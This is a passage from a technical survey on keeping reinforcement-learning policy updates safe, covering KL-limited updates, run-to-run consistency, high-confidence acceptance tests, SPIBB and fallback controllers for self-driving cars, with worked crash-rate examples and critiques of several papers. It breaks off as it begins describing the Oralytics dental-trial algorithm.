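Errors with the same sign add up over successive updates instead of cancelling. In the log of lane changes where the first crash comes at trial 700, the value estimated from the data before the crash is about 1 point too high for changing lane, which therefore appears 0.5 better than staying. Twenty updates on these data with λ = 1 raise the odds of changing lane to about 22,000 to 1. Even if later data correct the difference to −0.51, the policy needs another 20 updates to return to even odds. The limit on each update therefore still allows a large total change, and it delays the correction.

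Lingwei Zhu and Takamitsu Matsubara combined the KL penalty with a mixture like Kakade and Langford's in *Ensuring Monotonic Policy Improvement in Entropy-regularized Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Because the penalty limits how much the policy can change, they could derive a lower bound on improvement that requires only an average advantage. The learner uses this bound to set the size of each step. Their 2021 version, cautious policy programming, extended the method to Atari games and gave up some performance for stability.

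These guarantees also depend on accurate averages, which a critic may not provide. A network that only approximates the new policy can also change action probabilities in other states. Soft policy iteration, a related approach, rewards random behavior and keeps each new policy close to a softmax of the Q-values. Eshwar and colleagues note that its improvement guarantee is proven only in the tabular case.

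### Making separate training runs agree

Limiting each policy update within one run does not make a retrained policy behave like its predecessor. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with QED (Q-value Expectile Disagreement), which makes the policy more random where separate runs would probably disagree about the Q-values.

The theory uses softmax policies, which choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ). A low temperature τ makes the policy nearly greedy, and a high one makes all actions almost equally likely.

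Suppose two runs have different Q-values in some state, and let D be their largest difference for any action. Both runs use the temperature

τ = max(τ_min, D/κ)

where τ_min is a fixed minimum and κ is a number that the engineers choose. The theorem guarantees that the KL divergence between the two policies in that state is at most 2κ.

The proof compares the probabilities that the two policies give to the same action. The logarithm of their ratio has two parts. The first is the difference in Q-values divided by τ, which is at most κ. The second comes from the sums that make the probabilities add up to 1. Each term in one sum is within a factor of e^κ of the matching term in the other, so this part is also at most κ.

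For the lane decision, suppose one run estimates 10.1 for changing lane and another estimates 9.9, while both estimate 10.0 for staying. The largest difference between the runs is 0.2, so with κ at 0.1 and τ_min below 2, the temperature is 2. Suppose also that one lane change in 1,000 ends in a crash.

| Decision rule | Run 1 changes lane | Run 2 changes lane | Expected crashes per 10,000 decisions |
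|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | always | never | 10 and 0 |
| Softmax, τ = 2 | 51% of the time | 49% of the time | 5.1 and 4.9 |

The KL divergence between the softmax policies is about 0.001, far below the limit of 0.2. The two runs are now almost identical, but each decision is nearly a coin toss. The average crash rate is the same as before because the safe run has become more dangerous while the other has become safer. If the cars repeat the choice ten times per second with the same estimates, both have about a 97% chance of changing lane within half a second. Consistent policies are therefore not necessarily safe, and in this case it would have been better to copy the cautious one.

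A second theorem shows that the randomness can fade as the runs learn. If both runs make exact tabular updates with the same temperature, their disagreement shrinks by a factor of γ at each update. The temperature falls as the disagreement shrinks, and the Q-values approach the optimal values to within an error that depends on τ_min.

Stricter consistency slows this down. After *t* updates, the bound on the error includes the term

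D₀ ln(n) t γᵗ / κ

where D₀ is the initial disagreement and *n* is the number of actions. With D₀ at 1, two actions and γ at 0.99, setting κ to 1 lets this term grow to about 25 before it falls below 1 after roughly 600 updates. With κ at 0.1, it can reach about 250 and takes roughly 870 updates. The actual errors may be much smaller than these limits.

### Estimating disagreement from a single run

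A learner normally doesn't have access to Q-values from another run, so QED uses the difference between two critics trained in the same run, which actor-critic methods commonly include. In each state, it samples eight actions from the current policy and compares the two critics' values for each action. It summarises the differences with an expectile, a kind of average that here gives more weight to large differences, and scales the result to set the temperature. The temperature can't fall below the underlying method's standard value.

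Hussing and colleagues tested this substitute across 18 simulated control tasks. Early disagreement between the two critics explained 77% of the variation between tasks in how much separate runs disagreed (R² = 0.77). This supports using early critic disagreement to identify tasks where runs will differ. It does not show that the substitute meets the theorem's requirements, which are the right temperature in each state and the same temperature in both runs.

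Two critics can also make the same mistake, since they learn from the same data. If the log contains no crashes, both may value changing lanes at 10.5 and staying at 10. QED would detect no disagreement and leave the temperature at its minimum, even though changing lanes is the wrong decision.

Engineers also cannot simply raise the temperature everywhere. In a small experiment, an agent chose a number between −5 and 5, and the best rewards were near −2 and 2. Its data covered only choices between −3 and 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent learned the peak near −2. At 0.15, it sampled more choices outside the data, and the critic overestimated their value. These errors grew through bootstrapping until the policy moved away from both peaks. New data might have corrected the errors, but the agent could not collect any.

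To reduce this problem, Hussing and colleagues added QED to two versions of SAC designed to keep the critic stable. SAC-LN uses layer normalisation, and MAD-SAC also trains the critic on transitions generated by a learned model. They ran each method ten times per task, for 2 million steps each time.

QED reduced the KL divergence between final policies by a factor of about 100, and a well-chosen setting did so without lowering the average return. The strictest settings lowered it by about 5% with MAD-SAC and more than 10% with SAC-LN. Part of this loss came from slower learning, because the agent keeps exploring until its critics agree.

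Hussing and colleagues also compared the actions that the MAD-SAC policies took over 100 steps, because a lower KL divergence could mean only that the policies had become more random, as in the lane example. The actions had become much more similar too. In one task, three ordinary runs of a simulated cheetah began with a small hop, a walk and a medium hop. With QED, all three began with the same wide jump.

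The spread of returns between runs fell by up to 50% with MAD-SAC. It did not fall with SAC-LN, where some runs became unstable and failed to learn. Temperatures fixed throughout training also made policies more alike, but at the lowest divergence their average return was about 7% below QED's.

These results are more relevant to retraining than to online adaptation because they compare final policies from separate runs. An agent's performance could still drop sharply during training. Hussing and colleagues also acknowledge that disagreement can take a long time to disappear and that enforcing consistency reduces performance more on tasks with many action dimensions.

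### Larger batches once the policy settles

Larger batches make updates less noisy, but early in training they can make the agent slower to adapt to rapidly changing data. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (Park, 2026) therefore starts with small batches and enlarges them as the policy stabilizes.

The method compares the greedy actions of the current policy with those of an earlier copy on 2,048 recent states. The fraction of states where they differ, δ, is a measure of policy churn. Park tested it mainly with PQN, a version of Q-learning that plays many copies of a game in parallel instead of using a replay buffer. The method sets L, the number of steps it collects from each copy before training:

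L = 64 − 48 × ln(δ/0.05) / ln(0.95/0.05)

L is 16 when at least 95% of actions have changed and 64 when at most 5% have. If 20% have changed, L is about 41, which gives a batch of about 5,300 transitions from 128 copies of the game. The method adjusts L gradually, so one unusual comparison doesn't change the batch size abruptly.

Park compared it with three fixed batch sizes on ten Atari games, with three runs per game. Park claims the best score in eight games, but the published results show seven. The number falls to five when the comparison includes another adaptive method, which sets the batch size from the noise in the gradients. Some margins are tiny. In NameThisGame, the adaptive method scored 2.05 and the large fixed batch scored 2.04.

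The evidence for greater stability is weaker still. Scores varied less over the last 10% of training in six of the ten games, which could easily be chance. Gains with larger networks were sometimes substantial but uneven. With the largest network, the score rose from 0.81 to 2.66 in Phoenix but fell from 1.88 to 0.89 in KungFuMaster.

The method keeps the number of updates per batch constant, so raising L from 16 to 64 gives the learner a quarter as many updates per transition. Fewer updates may suit an agent that has nearly finished learning, but a low δ doesn't show that learning is nearly finished, since churn was also low in Schaul and colleagues' collapsed Freeway runs. An agent stuck on a bad policy would get larger batches and fewer updates per transition, even though its policy needed to change.

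## Testing an updated policy and keeping a fallback

Engineers can also leave the learning rule unchanged and decide separately whether each new policy may replace the old one. They can require the new policy to pass a statistical check, called an acceptance test, before release. They can also keep a fallback policy, a trusted controller that drives unless the learned policy has been shown to be better. Both methods require evidence about the new policy, which has hardly driven yet.

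### Testing a new policy on the old policy's data

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, proposed an acceptance test that doesn't require anyone to run the new policy. The engineers choose the lowest return they will accept, such as the current policy's return. They also choose δ, the highest acceptable probability of releasing a policy that falls below this limit. The test then has five steps:

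1. Record trajectories under the current policy, and put a fifth of them in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find one candidate policy that seems likely to pass.
3. Estimate the candidate's return from the test set.
4. Compute a lower bound on that return, which may be too high with probability at most δ.
5. Replace the current policy only if the bound reaches the limit.

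The test set has to stay separate from the data used to choose a candidate. If the engineers tested two bad candidates on the same data and released either one that passed, their chance of releasing a bad one could be as high as 2δ. A search through thousands of candidates would almost certainly find one that passed by luck.

Step 3 uses importance sampling, which gives more weight to the recorded trajectories that the candidate would produce more often. The weight of a trajectory is the product, over all its steps, of

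π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

Suppose the old policy stays in lane 75% of the time and the candidate stays 50% of the time. A recorded stay gets a weight of 0.5/0.75, or 2/3, and a recorded lane change gets 0.5/0.25, or 2. If the log contains three stays that each returned 8 and one lane change that returned 10, the weighted average is (3 × 2/3 × 8 + 2 × 10)/4 = 9, which is what the candidate would earn by choosing each action half the time. The method needs no model of the traffic because the probabilities of other drivers' actions are the same under both policies and cancel out.

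For step 4, Thomas and colleagues offer three lower bounds. The most cautious comes from another paper by the same researchers, *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). It scales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and cuts off any weighted return above a cap *c*. The bound is then

mean − 7c ln(2/δ) / [3(n − 1)] − √[2V ln(2/δ) / n]

where *n* is the number of test trajectories, and the mean and the variance V are those of the capped values. Capping can only lower the mean, so the bound remains valid. With a cap of 20 and δ at 0.05, the middle term alone subtracts 0.17 for 1,000 trajectories and 0.017 for 10,000.

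The other two bounds are tighter but rely on assumptions that are usually false. One assumes the average is normally distributed. The other, called the BCa bootstrap, draws 2,000 new samples from the recorded values and measures how much their averages vary. Thomas and colleagues compared all three bounds on artificial data with rare, very high values, allowing an error rate of 5%. The cautious bound made no errors in 100,000 trials, while the bootstrap's error rate was close to 5%.

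The bootstrap is more dangerous in driving, where the rare values are very low. In the earlier lane-change example, 37% of logs with 1,000 trials contain no crash. Every resample of such a log has the same average, 10.5, so the bootstrap gives a lower bound of 10.5 and the engineers wrongly prefer changing lane to staying, which returns 10. The cautious bound avoids this mistake because its scale must include the −1,000 return for a crash. It would require about 17,400 crash-free lane changes before allowing the switch.

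### Why greedy policies are hard to test on old data

Importance sampling works well when both policies are random and fairly similar. A greedy candidate gives probability 1 to one action in each state and 0 to the rest, so any recorded trajectory that contains a different action gets a weight of zero.

Suppose the car can choose between two actions, and the old policy takes its non-greedy action 5% of the time. Where the candidate disagrees with the old policy's greedy choice, only 5% of the recorded decisions match the candidate, and each match multiplies the weight by 20. Some data is also unusable where the policies agree, because 5% of the recorded actions there were exploratory. The table shows the result for trajectories of 100 decisions, which last ten seconds if the car decides ten times per second.

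| Decisions where the candidate disagrees | Trajectories with a weight above zero | Weight of each one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 169 | 169 |
| 1 | 1 in 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 1 in 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| 9 | 1 in 55 trillion | 55 trillion |

In Schaul and colleagues' experiments, one DoubleDQN update caused about 9% policy churn, so nine disagreements in 100 is not an extreme case. Importance sampling discards the trajectories that don't match the changed decisions, even if the changes are harmless. If the old policy never explored, the log would contain no evidence about any changed decision.

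Thomas and colleagues can reduce this problem by searching only among mixtures of the current policy and a new one. They use mixtures to prevent overfitting, but mixing also keeps the weights moderate. If the new policy makes up 10% of the mixture, a recorded exploratory action that it prefers gets a weight of 2.9 instead of 20, and the old greedy action gets 0.9 instead of zero, so every trajectory contributes to the estimate. But the car then follows the new policy in only one decision out of ten.

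This approach resembles Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration, but it decides how much to change the policy by testing on recorded data instead of using a worst-case formula. When Thomas and colleagues applied conservative policy iteration to a small grid world, it needed more trajectories to make one change than their whole experiment covered.

### Keeping the old action where data are few

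*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Des Combes, 2017) limits how the new policy can differ from the old one. Its method, SPIBB, counts how often each action occurs in each state of the dataset. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for that action. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough data. "Bootstrapping" here means relying on the old policy and is unrelated to bootstrapped targets.

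The paper illustrates this with a state that has four actions:

| Estimated value | Enough data? | Old policy | SPIBB | Looser version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | no | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Second | yes | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| Third | yes | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest | no | 10% | 10% | 0% |

A greedy policy would always take the first action. SPIBB leaves it at 20%, because its high estimate is based on little data. The looser version also never raises the probability of a poorly sampled action, but it can lower that probability. According to *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), only the stricter version has a safety proof, while the looser one improves results in practice. The paper's method, Soft-SPIBB, replaces the fixed rule with a gradual one.

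The protection depends on the threshold. The Soft-SPIBB experiments used a threshold of 10 observations, which gave the best compromise between safety and average return. But if returns lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality only guarantees with 95% confidence that an average of ten observations is within 0.43 of the true value. Reducing this margin to 0.05 takes about 740 observations, and even that would be too few for the lane-change example. With a threshold of 10, a car could start changing lane after ten trials without a crash, which provide almost no evidence about a crash rate of one in 1,000.

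SPIBB also requires the old policy's probabilities, which engineers may not have if human drivers produced the data. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB in problems with finitely many states when the old policy is estimated from the data. It also cites earlier experiments on a task with continuous states, where both methods were more reliable than Double DQN and had higher average returns.

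On a real road, exactly the same state almost never occurs twice, so engineers must group similar states into cells before they can count them. If 21 numbers describe each state and each number's range is split into ten intervals, there are 10²¹ possible cells. Most would contain no data, and SPIBB would leave the old policy unchanged in those cells. Wider cells would contain more data but might combine a safe gap in traffic with a dangerous one.

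### How many trials a test needs

Engineers can avoid importance sampling by running the candidate in a simulator or on a test track, but they need enough trials to notice rare failures. If a policy crashes in one trial out of 1,000, the chance that *n* trials contain no crash is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 2,995 trials. Engineers therefore need about 3,000 crash-free trials to show, with 95% confidence, that the crash rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one crash occurs, they need about 4,740 trials in total.

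A good policy can easily fail this test. If its true crash rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a crash. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

Comparing two policies takes far more trials. Suppose the old policy crashes 1.0 times per 1,000 trials and the update crashes 1.5 times. The engineers want to detect this increase 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal. The number of trials for each policy is approximately

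(1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two crash rates, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for 5% and 80%. This gives about 62,000 trials per policy. If long service has already established the old policy's rate, the new one needs about 29,000. Even then, engineers who release the update whenever there is no alarm would release this worse policy 20% of the time.

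The number of trips needed grows as crashes become rarer. By the same formula, distinguishing 1.0 from 1.5 crashes per million trips takes 62 million trips per policy. Simulated trips are easier to collect, but the result applies to the simulator's drivers, who may not make the mistakes that cause real crashes.

Engineers can run fewer trials by focusing on situations where the two policies choose different actions. If the policies differ only when the car is behind a slow truck, engineers don't need to test them on empty roads. With policy churn, however, the changed decisions may be scattered across many kinds of road.

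### How false acceptances add up

A learner that keeps producing updates has to pass many tests. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues also described an incremental version of their method, which repeats the test as new data arrive. They put the chance of accepting at least one policy below the limit over *k* rounds at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ, capped at 1, in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ at 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds.

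The true probability may be lower. If the tests were independent, it would be at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ. But the rounds share training data, and Thomas left open whether this smaller bound holds. The next table uses the smaller bound for ten candidates that are each just bad enough to pass with probability δ.

| Confidence level of each test | δ | Chance that at least one of ten bad candidates passes |
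|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 97% |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 89% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 65% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 40% |
| 0.995 | 0.005 | 5% |

Candidates that are much worse would pass less often. Still, a confidence level that sounds high for one release can be low for a car that updates every week. Keeping the total risk at 5% over ten updates requires 99.5% confidence in each, which raises the number of crash-free trials needed per update from about 3,000 to 5,300. For 100 updates, it is about 7,600. The number grows slowly, but the engineers have to run that many trials for every update.

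Small losses can also accumulate even when every test works as intended. Ahmed, Bergou and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling*, proposed running the old and new policies after each update and keeping the new one only if its average return is at least as high. Their theorem covers T updates. With returns between 0 and 1, the number of trajectories per policy must be at least

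ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is then within ε of the true return. For 100 updates, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this takes about 41,500 trajectories for each policy at each update. For 1,000 updates, it takes only 53,000.

But if both estimates can be off by up to ε, each accepted update can lower the true return by up to 2ε. In this example, 50 accepted updates that each lose 0.02 could reduce the return from 1 to 0. Ahmed and colleagues describe the result as monotonic improvement, but the theorem allows this gradual decline.

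Engineers could prevent losses from accumulating across updates by storing the score each policy received when it was accepted and requiring the next policy to score at least as high. The stored scores would then never fall. Since each score is within ε of the policy's true return, the total loss in true return could not exceed 2ε, however many of the T updates were accepted. This works only if the environment stays the same.

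Ahmed and colleagues applied the method to PPO and two other policy-gradient algorithms, one of which also learns Q-values, on eight simulated control tasks. Learning was up to 1.5 times faster, and the variance of returns fell by a factor of up to 1.75. The method runs every candidate policy before accepting or rejecting it, so testing one on a real road could cause a crash.

### An acceptance test for a driving policy

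*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) adapts the 2015 test to driving. Its actor-critic method, HCPI-RL, trains candidate policies with PPO's update. In each round, the current policy drives 39 simulated trajectories. The system uses 13 to train a candidate and the other 26 to test it. The candidate replaces the current policy if the bootstrap lower bound on the candidate's return exceeds the current policy's estimated return.

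They tested it in three situations:

- A truck 15 metres ahead suddenly cuts in from the next lane.
- A vehicle ten metres ahead brakes hard.
- The car cruises on a congested three-lane motorway.

HCPI-RL's final return was 44.7% higher than PPO's in the cut-in test, 108.2% higher in the braking test and 64.4% higher on the motorway. Its return rose steadily during training, while PPO's fluctuated. The trained policy had no collisions in 100 episodes of each of the two emergency tests, so we can be 95% confident that its collision rate in each was below about 3%.

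Hu and colleagues also compared confidence levels of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the emergency tests. A higher level led to fewer policy changes and steadier improvement, but the learner had to collect more data before a candidate passed. This expected trade-off is good evidence that the test affects stability, but it doesn't show that the stated confidence levels are correct.

There are three reasons to doubt that they are. A test set of 26 trajectories without a collision rules out only collision rates above 11%. The method adds to the test set after each rejection and empties it only after an acceptance, so it may test several candidates in a row on some of the same data until one passes. It also compares a lower bound on the candidate's return with an estimate of the current policy's return, and that estimate could be too low.

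The scale of the returns can also make the test too easy to pass. Thomas and colleagues scale returns from 0 to 1, while HCPI-RL scales them from −1 to 1. An importance weight is the product of the ratios at each step, so 50 steps with a ratio of 0.9 give a weight of about 0.005. If nearly all the weights are this small, the candidate's estimated return is close to zero. Zero is the worst possible return on Thomas and colleagues' scale, so the candidate fails, but it is the middle of HCPI-RL's scale. If the current policy averages −0.5 on that scale, a very different candidate could pass with almost no evidence that it drives well.

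The test also guards only against a drop in the total return, which combines speed, comfort, risk and collisions. A collision subtracts 20 points, while driving at the speed limit adds 1.5 points per step, so about 13 steps at that speed offset the penalty itself. Early in training, the comfort and risk scores fell while the total rose, because the car drove aggressively to gain speed. Both scores later recovered.

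### Choosing between a learned policy and a fallback while driving

An acceptance test approves or rejects a whole policy. A car can instead choose between the learned policy and a fallback at every step, so it can still use the learned policy on the motorway even if that policy is unreliable at roundabouts.

*Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) combines a learned policy with a rule-based one. The learned policy takes over only if the rule-based policy seems to have difficulty and confidence in the learned policy is high. In a simulated two-lane roundabout, the combination outperformed either policy alone.

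The system calculates confidence from the recorded data using the standard central limit theorem (Lindeberg–Lévy). Under this theorem, the average of many independent returns is approximately normal, with an error that shrinks with more observations. Like the bootstrap, this method handles rare crashes poorly. If every recorded lane change returned 10.5, the measured spread is zero and the system assigns full confidence to the wrong answer.

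The successor, DCARL, was designed so that more training always improves or maintains performance. *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, which uses a "worst confidence value" and learns from data collected while driving, without long training beforehand. The researchers tested it in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, which they also demonstrated at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. They report that it matched or outperformed the default driving policy at every stage, and they provide a video comparing it with a classical value-based agent.

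A pessimistic estimate is a sensible way to decide when to switch to the updated policy, because it stays low until there is enough evidence. But as with Reliable Policy Iteration, the true return can fall while the lower bound on it rises, even if the true return stays above the fallback's. Road demonstrations also can't show that the crash rate is low unless they include thousands of comparable trials.

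### Ten Q-networks that vote

Zhou, Cao and colleagues built a value-based system called UBRL (*Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, 2023). Its ten Q-networks start from different random parameters, and each trains on a random 80% of the data. The fallback is a planner that generates seven possible paths, predicts where other vehicles will go and takes the best-scoring path without a predicted collision. If it predicts a collision on every path, it brakes.

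The networks vote on which action is better than the fallback's. The car takes the winning action only if three conditions hold:

- The ten networks' average estimate for it is at least as high as for the fallback's action.
- The share of networks that prefer it exceeds a threshold.
- Both actions have been used in training often enough in similar states.

UBRL's training target also differs from that of ordinary Q-learning. Instead of the highest estimate in the next state, it uses the estimate for the fallback's action there:

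r + γQ(s′, fallback's action in s′)

The Q-values therefore estimate what happens if the car takes one learned action and then follows the fallback. This avoids the overestimation that comes from taking a maximum. It also gives a clear reason to expect improvement over the fallback, because the policy improvement theorem would apply if these Q-values were exact. But the car can't recognise a plan that needs two learned actions in a row.

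Zhou and colleagues tested UBRL on a left turn at a simulated junction without traffic lights, where other vehicles came from both directions and behaved unpredictably. The learners collected about 300,000 frames over 30,000 attempts, and each saved version then made 1,000 test attempts. UBRL's success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8% and was above the fallback's at every stage. A learned policy without the fallback performed worse than the fallback until it had collected about 120,000 frames.

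In one test, the learned policy would have accelerated across the junction in a situation that had never occurred in training. UBRL braked instead, avoided a possible collision with a turning car, and returned control to the learned policy less than half a second later.

This is good evidence that switching can protect an undertrained Q-learner, but the safeguards depend on hand-chosen settings. When the researchers raised the voting threshold above 0.4, the car used the learned policy less often and its success rate fell. Requiring too much training for each action also reduced success. The best settings for this junction may be wrong for another.

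The training count measures updates, not separate observations, so one lucky lane change replayed 80 times counts as much as 80 different lane changes. Disagreement between the networks provides some further protection, but it did not sharply separate cases with many updates from cases with few or none. In three examples, the variance between networks was 0.005 after 431 updates, 0.013 after 38 and 0.017 after none.

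Success rate is also a poor measure of safety here. An attempt fails if the car collides or if it stops for about five seconds, and both outcomes give a reward of zero. Suppose a fallback gets stuck in 30% of attempts and collides in 2%, while a learned policy never gets stuck but collides in 5%. The learned policy succeeds 95% of the time instead of 68%, so it is much better by UBRL's measure, even though it collides more than twice as often.

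### A fallback learned from people

A fallback doesn't have to follow hand-written rules. In *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the car first learns a policy from a person who takes over when it drives badly. This policy becomes the fallback, and a copy of it continues to learn from rewards. The method, C-HAC, is actor-critic, and its critic predicts a normal distribution of returns with a mean Q and a standard deviation σ. The car uses the reward-trained policy only if

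Φ[(Q_new − Q_fallback) / √(σ²_new + σ²_fallback)] > 1 − δ

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable lies below a given value. Li and colleagues set δ to 0.15, so the car requires 85% confidence.

They trained it on simulated roads with junctions, roundabouts, obstacles and other traffic:

| Method | Success rate | Crashes per test episode | Crashes during training |
|---|---|---|---|
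| Same actor-critic method without human help | 77% | 0.47 | about 7,440 |
| Human-guided policy alone | 83% | 0.31 | 32 |
| C-HAC | 91% | 0.16 | 176 |

The human-guided policy trained for only 50,000 steps, compared with a million for the others. C-HAC's results come from three runs.

The human guidance and the fallback together prevented most of the training crashes. But when Li and colleagues switched on learning from rewards, C-HAC's performance still fell by 20% before it recovered. The drop was 50% when the car compared average returns without requiring 85% confidence, and 70% without a fallback. The confidence rule helped, but C-HAC was temporarily worse than the policy it started from.

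Li and colleagues also present a theorem that is meant to limit such losses:

J_combined ≥ J_fallback − (1 − β) √2 σ_max Φ⁻¹(δ) / (1 − γ)

J is the expected return, σ_max is the largest standard deviation, and β measures how much the fallback intervenes. Because Φ⁻¹(0.15) is about −1.04, the formula subtracts a negative number and so guarantees a gain over the fallback that increases with uncertainty, which can't be right in general. The error comes from a step in the proof that turns an upper limit on the difference between the policies into a lower limit. If the sign were reversed, the formula would allow a loss of up to 147 points with σ_max at 1 and γ at 0.99.

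In a road test at Tianjin University, a small vehicle learned for 100,000 steps under human supervision, which takes under three hours at ten decisions per second. It then completed its training route, and the researchers also tested it on a different one. It yielded to a pedestrian, steered around obstacles and crossed a busy junction. The test shows that the method can run on a real vehicle, but it doesn't measure how often the method would fail.

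### What "never worse than the fallback" means

All of these systems estimate their own confidence, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is. All ten of UBRL's networks can predict that changing lane is safe if the data contain no crashes. If the data contain one crash, about two of the networks will not have trained on it.

C-HAC has a different problem, because its standard deviation measures how much returns vary from trip to trip. Zhou and colleagues distinguish this randomness, which comes from traffic, from uncertainty caused by too little training data. More data reduces only the second. In the lane-change example with a crash rate of one in 10,000, changing lane is better by 0.40, but its return has a standard deviation of about 10.1. C-HAC's formula therefore gives only 52% confidence that changing lane is better, and this confidence would not reach 85% even if the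 car knew both values exactly.

The fallback may also be a poor standard for judging a learned policy. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the rule-based planner avoided a collision in about 27% of the cut-in episodes and in none of the braking episodes. A learned policy could be better than this planner and still be far too dangerous to release. On the motorway, the same planner succeeded more often than PPO, so how useful it was as a fallback depended on the situation.

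Even a perfect test can become invalid when driving conditions change. Thomas and colleagues assume that the environment responds the same way during and after testing, and they warn that their guarantees are otherwise only approximate. For example, changing lanes might be the better choice in summer, when it causes one crash in 10,000 trials. If ice raises the rate to one in 1,000, staying in the lane becomes better, and the updated policy is now worse than its fallback even though the test was correct for summer.

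The car could detect this from its own crashes. At the summer rate, two or more crashes in 2,000 lane changes would occur only about 1.7% of the time, so they would be a strong warning. A simulator or test track could provide the warning without injuring anyone, but only if the engineers knew which change in traffic to test. They would then need thousands of new trials, which might not be finished before the ice melted.

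## Learning during operation in safety-critical systems

A car that learned while driving might respond to the ice before its engineers had finished testing a new version. It might also respond to a few lucky lane changes. The danger depends partly on how the engineers connect the learner to the controls:

- In direct learning, the car updates its policy in service and acts on the result at once.
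- In shadow learning, the car also updates a policy in service, but that policy only proposes actions while a fixed policy drives.
- In periodic release, the cars only collect data. Engineers retrain the policy centrally, test it and send the same fixed version to every car.

### What reaches the road

Direct learning exposes passengers to every kind of instability, including policy churn, oscillation and forgetting. It also leaves almost no time to test each policy. Suppose a car updates its policy once a minute and changes lane about as often. Each version makes roughly one lane change before the next replaces it, but engineers need about 3,000 crash-free lane changes to show that a version's crash rate is below one in 1,000. They can estimate the average crash rate over many versions, but the version now driving may be much worse than average. The car could reload earlier parameters within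 seconds, but the engineers wouldn't know which ones were safe.

Shadow learning keeps these changes off the road, but when the fixed policy acts differently from what the learner proposes, the learner never sees what its proposal would have led to. Like Ostrovski and colleagues' passive agents, it may get worse even when it trains on a good policy's data. A shadow learner can therefore agree with the fixed policy 99% of the time and still be dangerous in the other 1%. Engineers can discard bad proposals before anyone gets hurt, but drivers don't benefit from good ones until engineers let the learner act.

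Periodic releases keep performance drops during training from affecting cars on the road, but training runs can still produce policies of different quality, and a bad release reaches the whole fleet. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 cars that each make 20 trips a day, and a release raises the crash rate from 1.0 to 1.5 per million trips. If the engineers already know the old rate, a test with the same error rates as before needs about 29 million trips to detect the increase. That takes 145 days, during which the release causes 14 or 15 extra crashes. Restoring the old version is easier than detecting the increase, if the engineers kept that version.

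Releasing the update to a tenth of the fleet first would not reduce this harm. The test would still need 29 million trips, so the same number of extra crashes would occur, spread over four years. But a staged release helps with obvious failures. If the new version crashed once in 1,000 trips and the engineers took a day to react, a full release would cause 200 crashes and a staged one would cause 20.

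### Why old evidence does not cover a new version

The old version may have completed 100 million trips, and engineers would like to count them towards the new version's safety. Suppose both policies are deterministic and traffic conditions stay the same. On a trip where the two policies never disagree, the car behaves identically under either version. The new version can therefore add crashes only on trips with at least one disagreement. If *q* is the share of such trips, then

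new crash rate ≤ old crash rate + q

Engineers can measure *q* without letting the new version drive, by running it on recorded trips and finding the first decision where it disagrees with the old version. If the old version crashes once per million trips and the policies disagree on 1% of trips, the bound allows 10,001 crashes per million. The bound guarantees at most two crashes per million only if the policies disagree on no more than one trip in a million. If 9% policy churn were scattered at random over a trip's 100 decisions, nearly every trip would contain a disagreement, and the old version's record would put almost no limit on the new version's crash rate.

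The true crash rate is probably far below this bound because many changed decisions are harmless, but engineers need evidence about the new version to show that.

A lower average crash rate is not enough either, because the rate can still rise in some conditions. Suppose a release halves the crash rate on dry roads, from 1.0 to 0.5 per million trips, but quadruples it in rain, from 1.0 to 4.0. If 10% of trips are in rain, the overall rate falls from 1.0 to 0.85. Engineers who count rainy trips separately need about 1.2 million of them to detect the problem, or 12 million trips in total. If the failure instead affected only trips that meet a fire engine, and those were one in 10,000, they would need 12 billion trips in total. Replaying situations that earlier versions handled well can reveal some failures much sooner, but only in situations the engineers have saved.

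### How a driving fleet changes its software

A Waymo recall illustrates periodic release. In May 2025 the company, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, recalled 1,212 cars because they could hit gates and chains. The recall covered software released before 7 November 2024, and Waymo had already installed a newer version.

Defining a defect by release date makes sense if cars with the same release drive the same way. The recall doesn't show how Waymo trains its driving policy or whether any smaller component adapts inside the car, so it can't show whether any operator uses value-based learning in its vehicles.

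### An online learner in a dental trial

Health researchers have documented direct learning in much more detail. Oralytics is a phone-based program that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, describe its 79-participant trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024. Twice a day for 70 days, the algorithm decided whether to send each participant a prompt. Every Sunday, it updated its decision rule using everyone's data.

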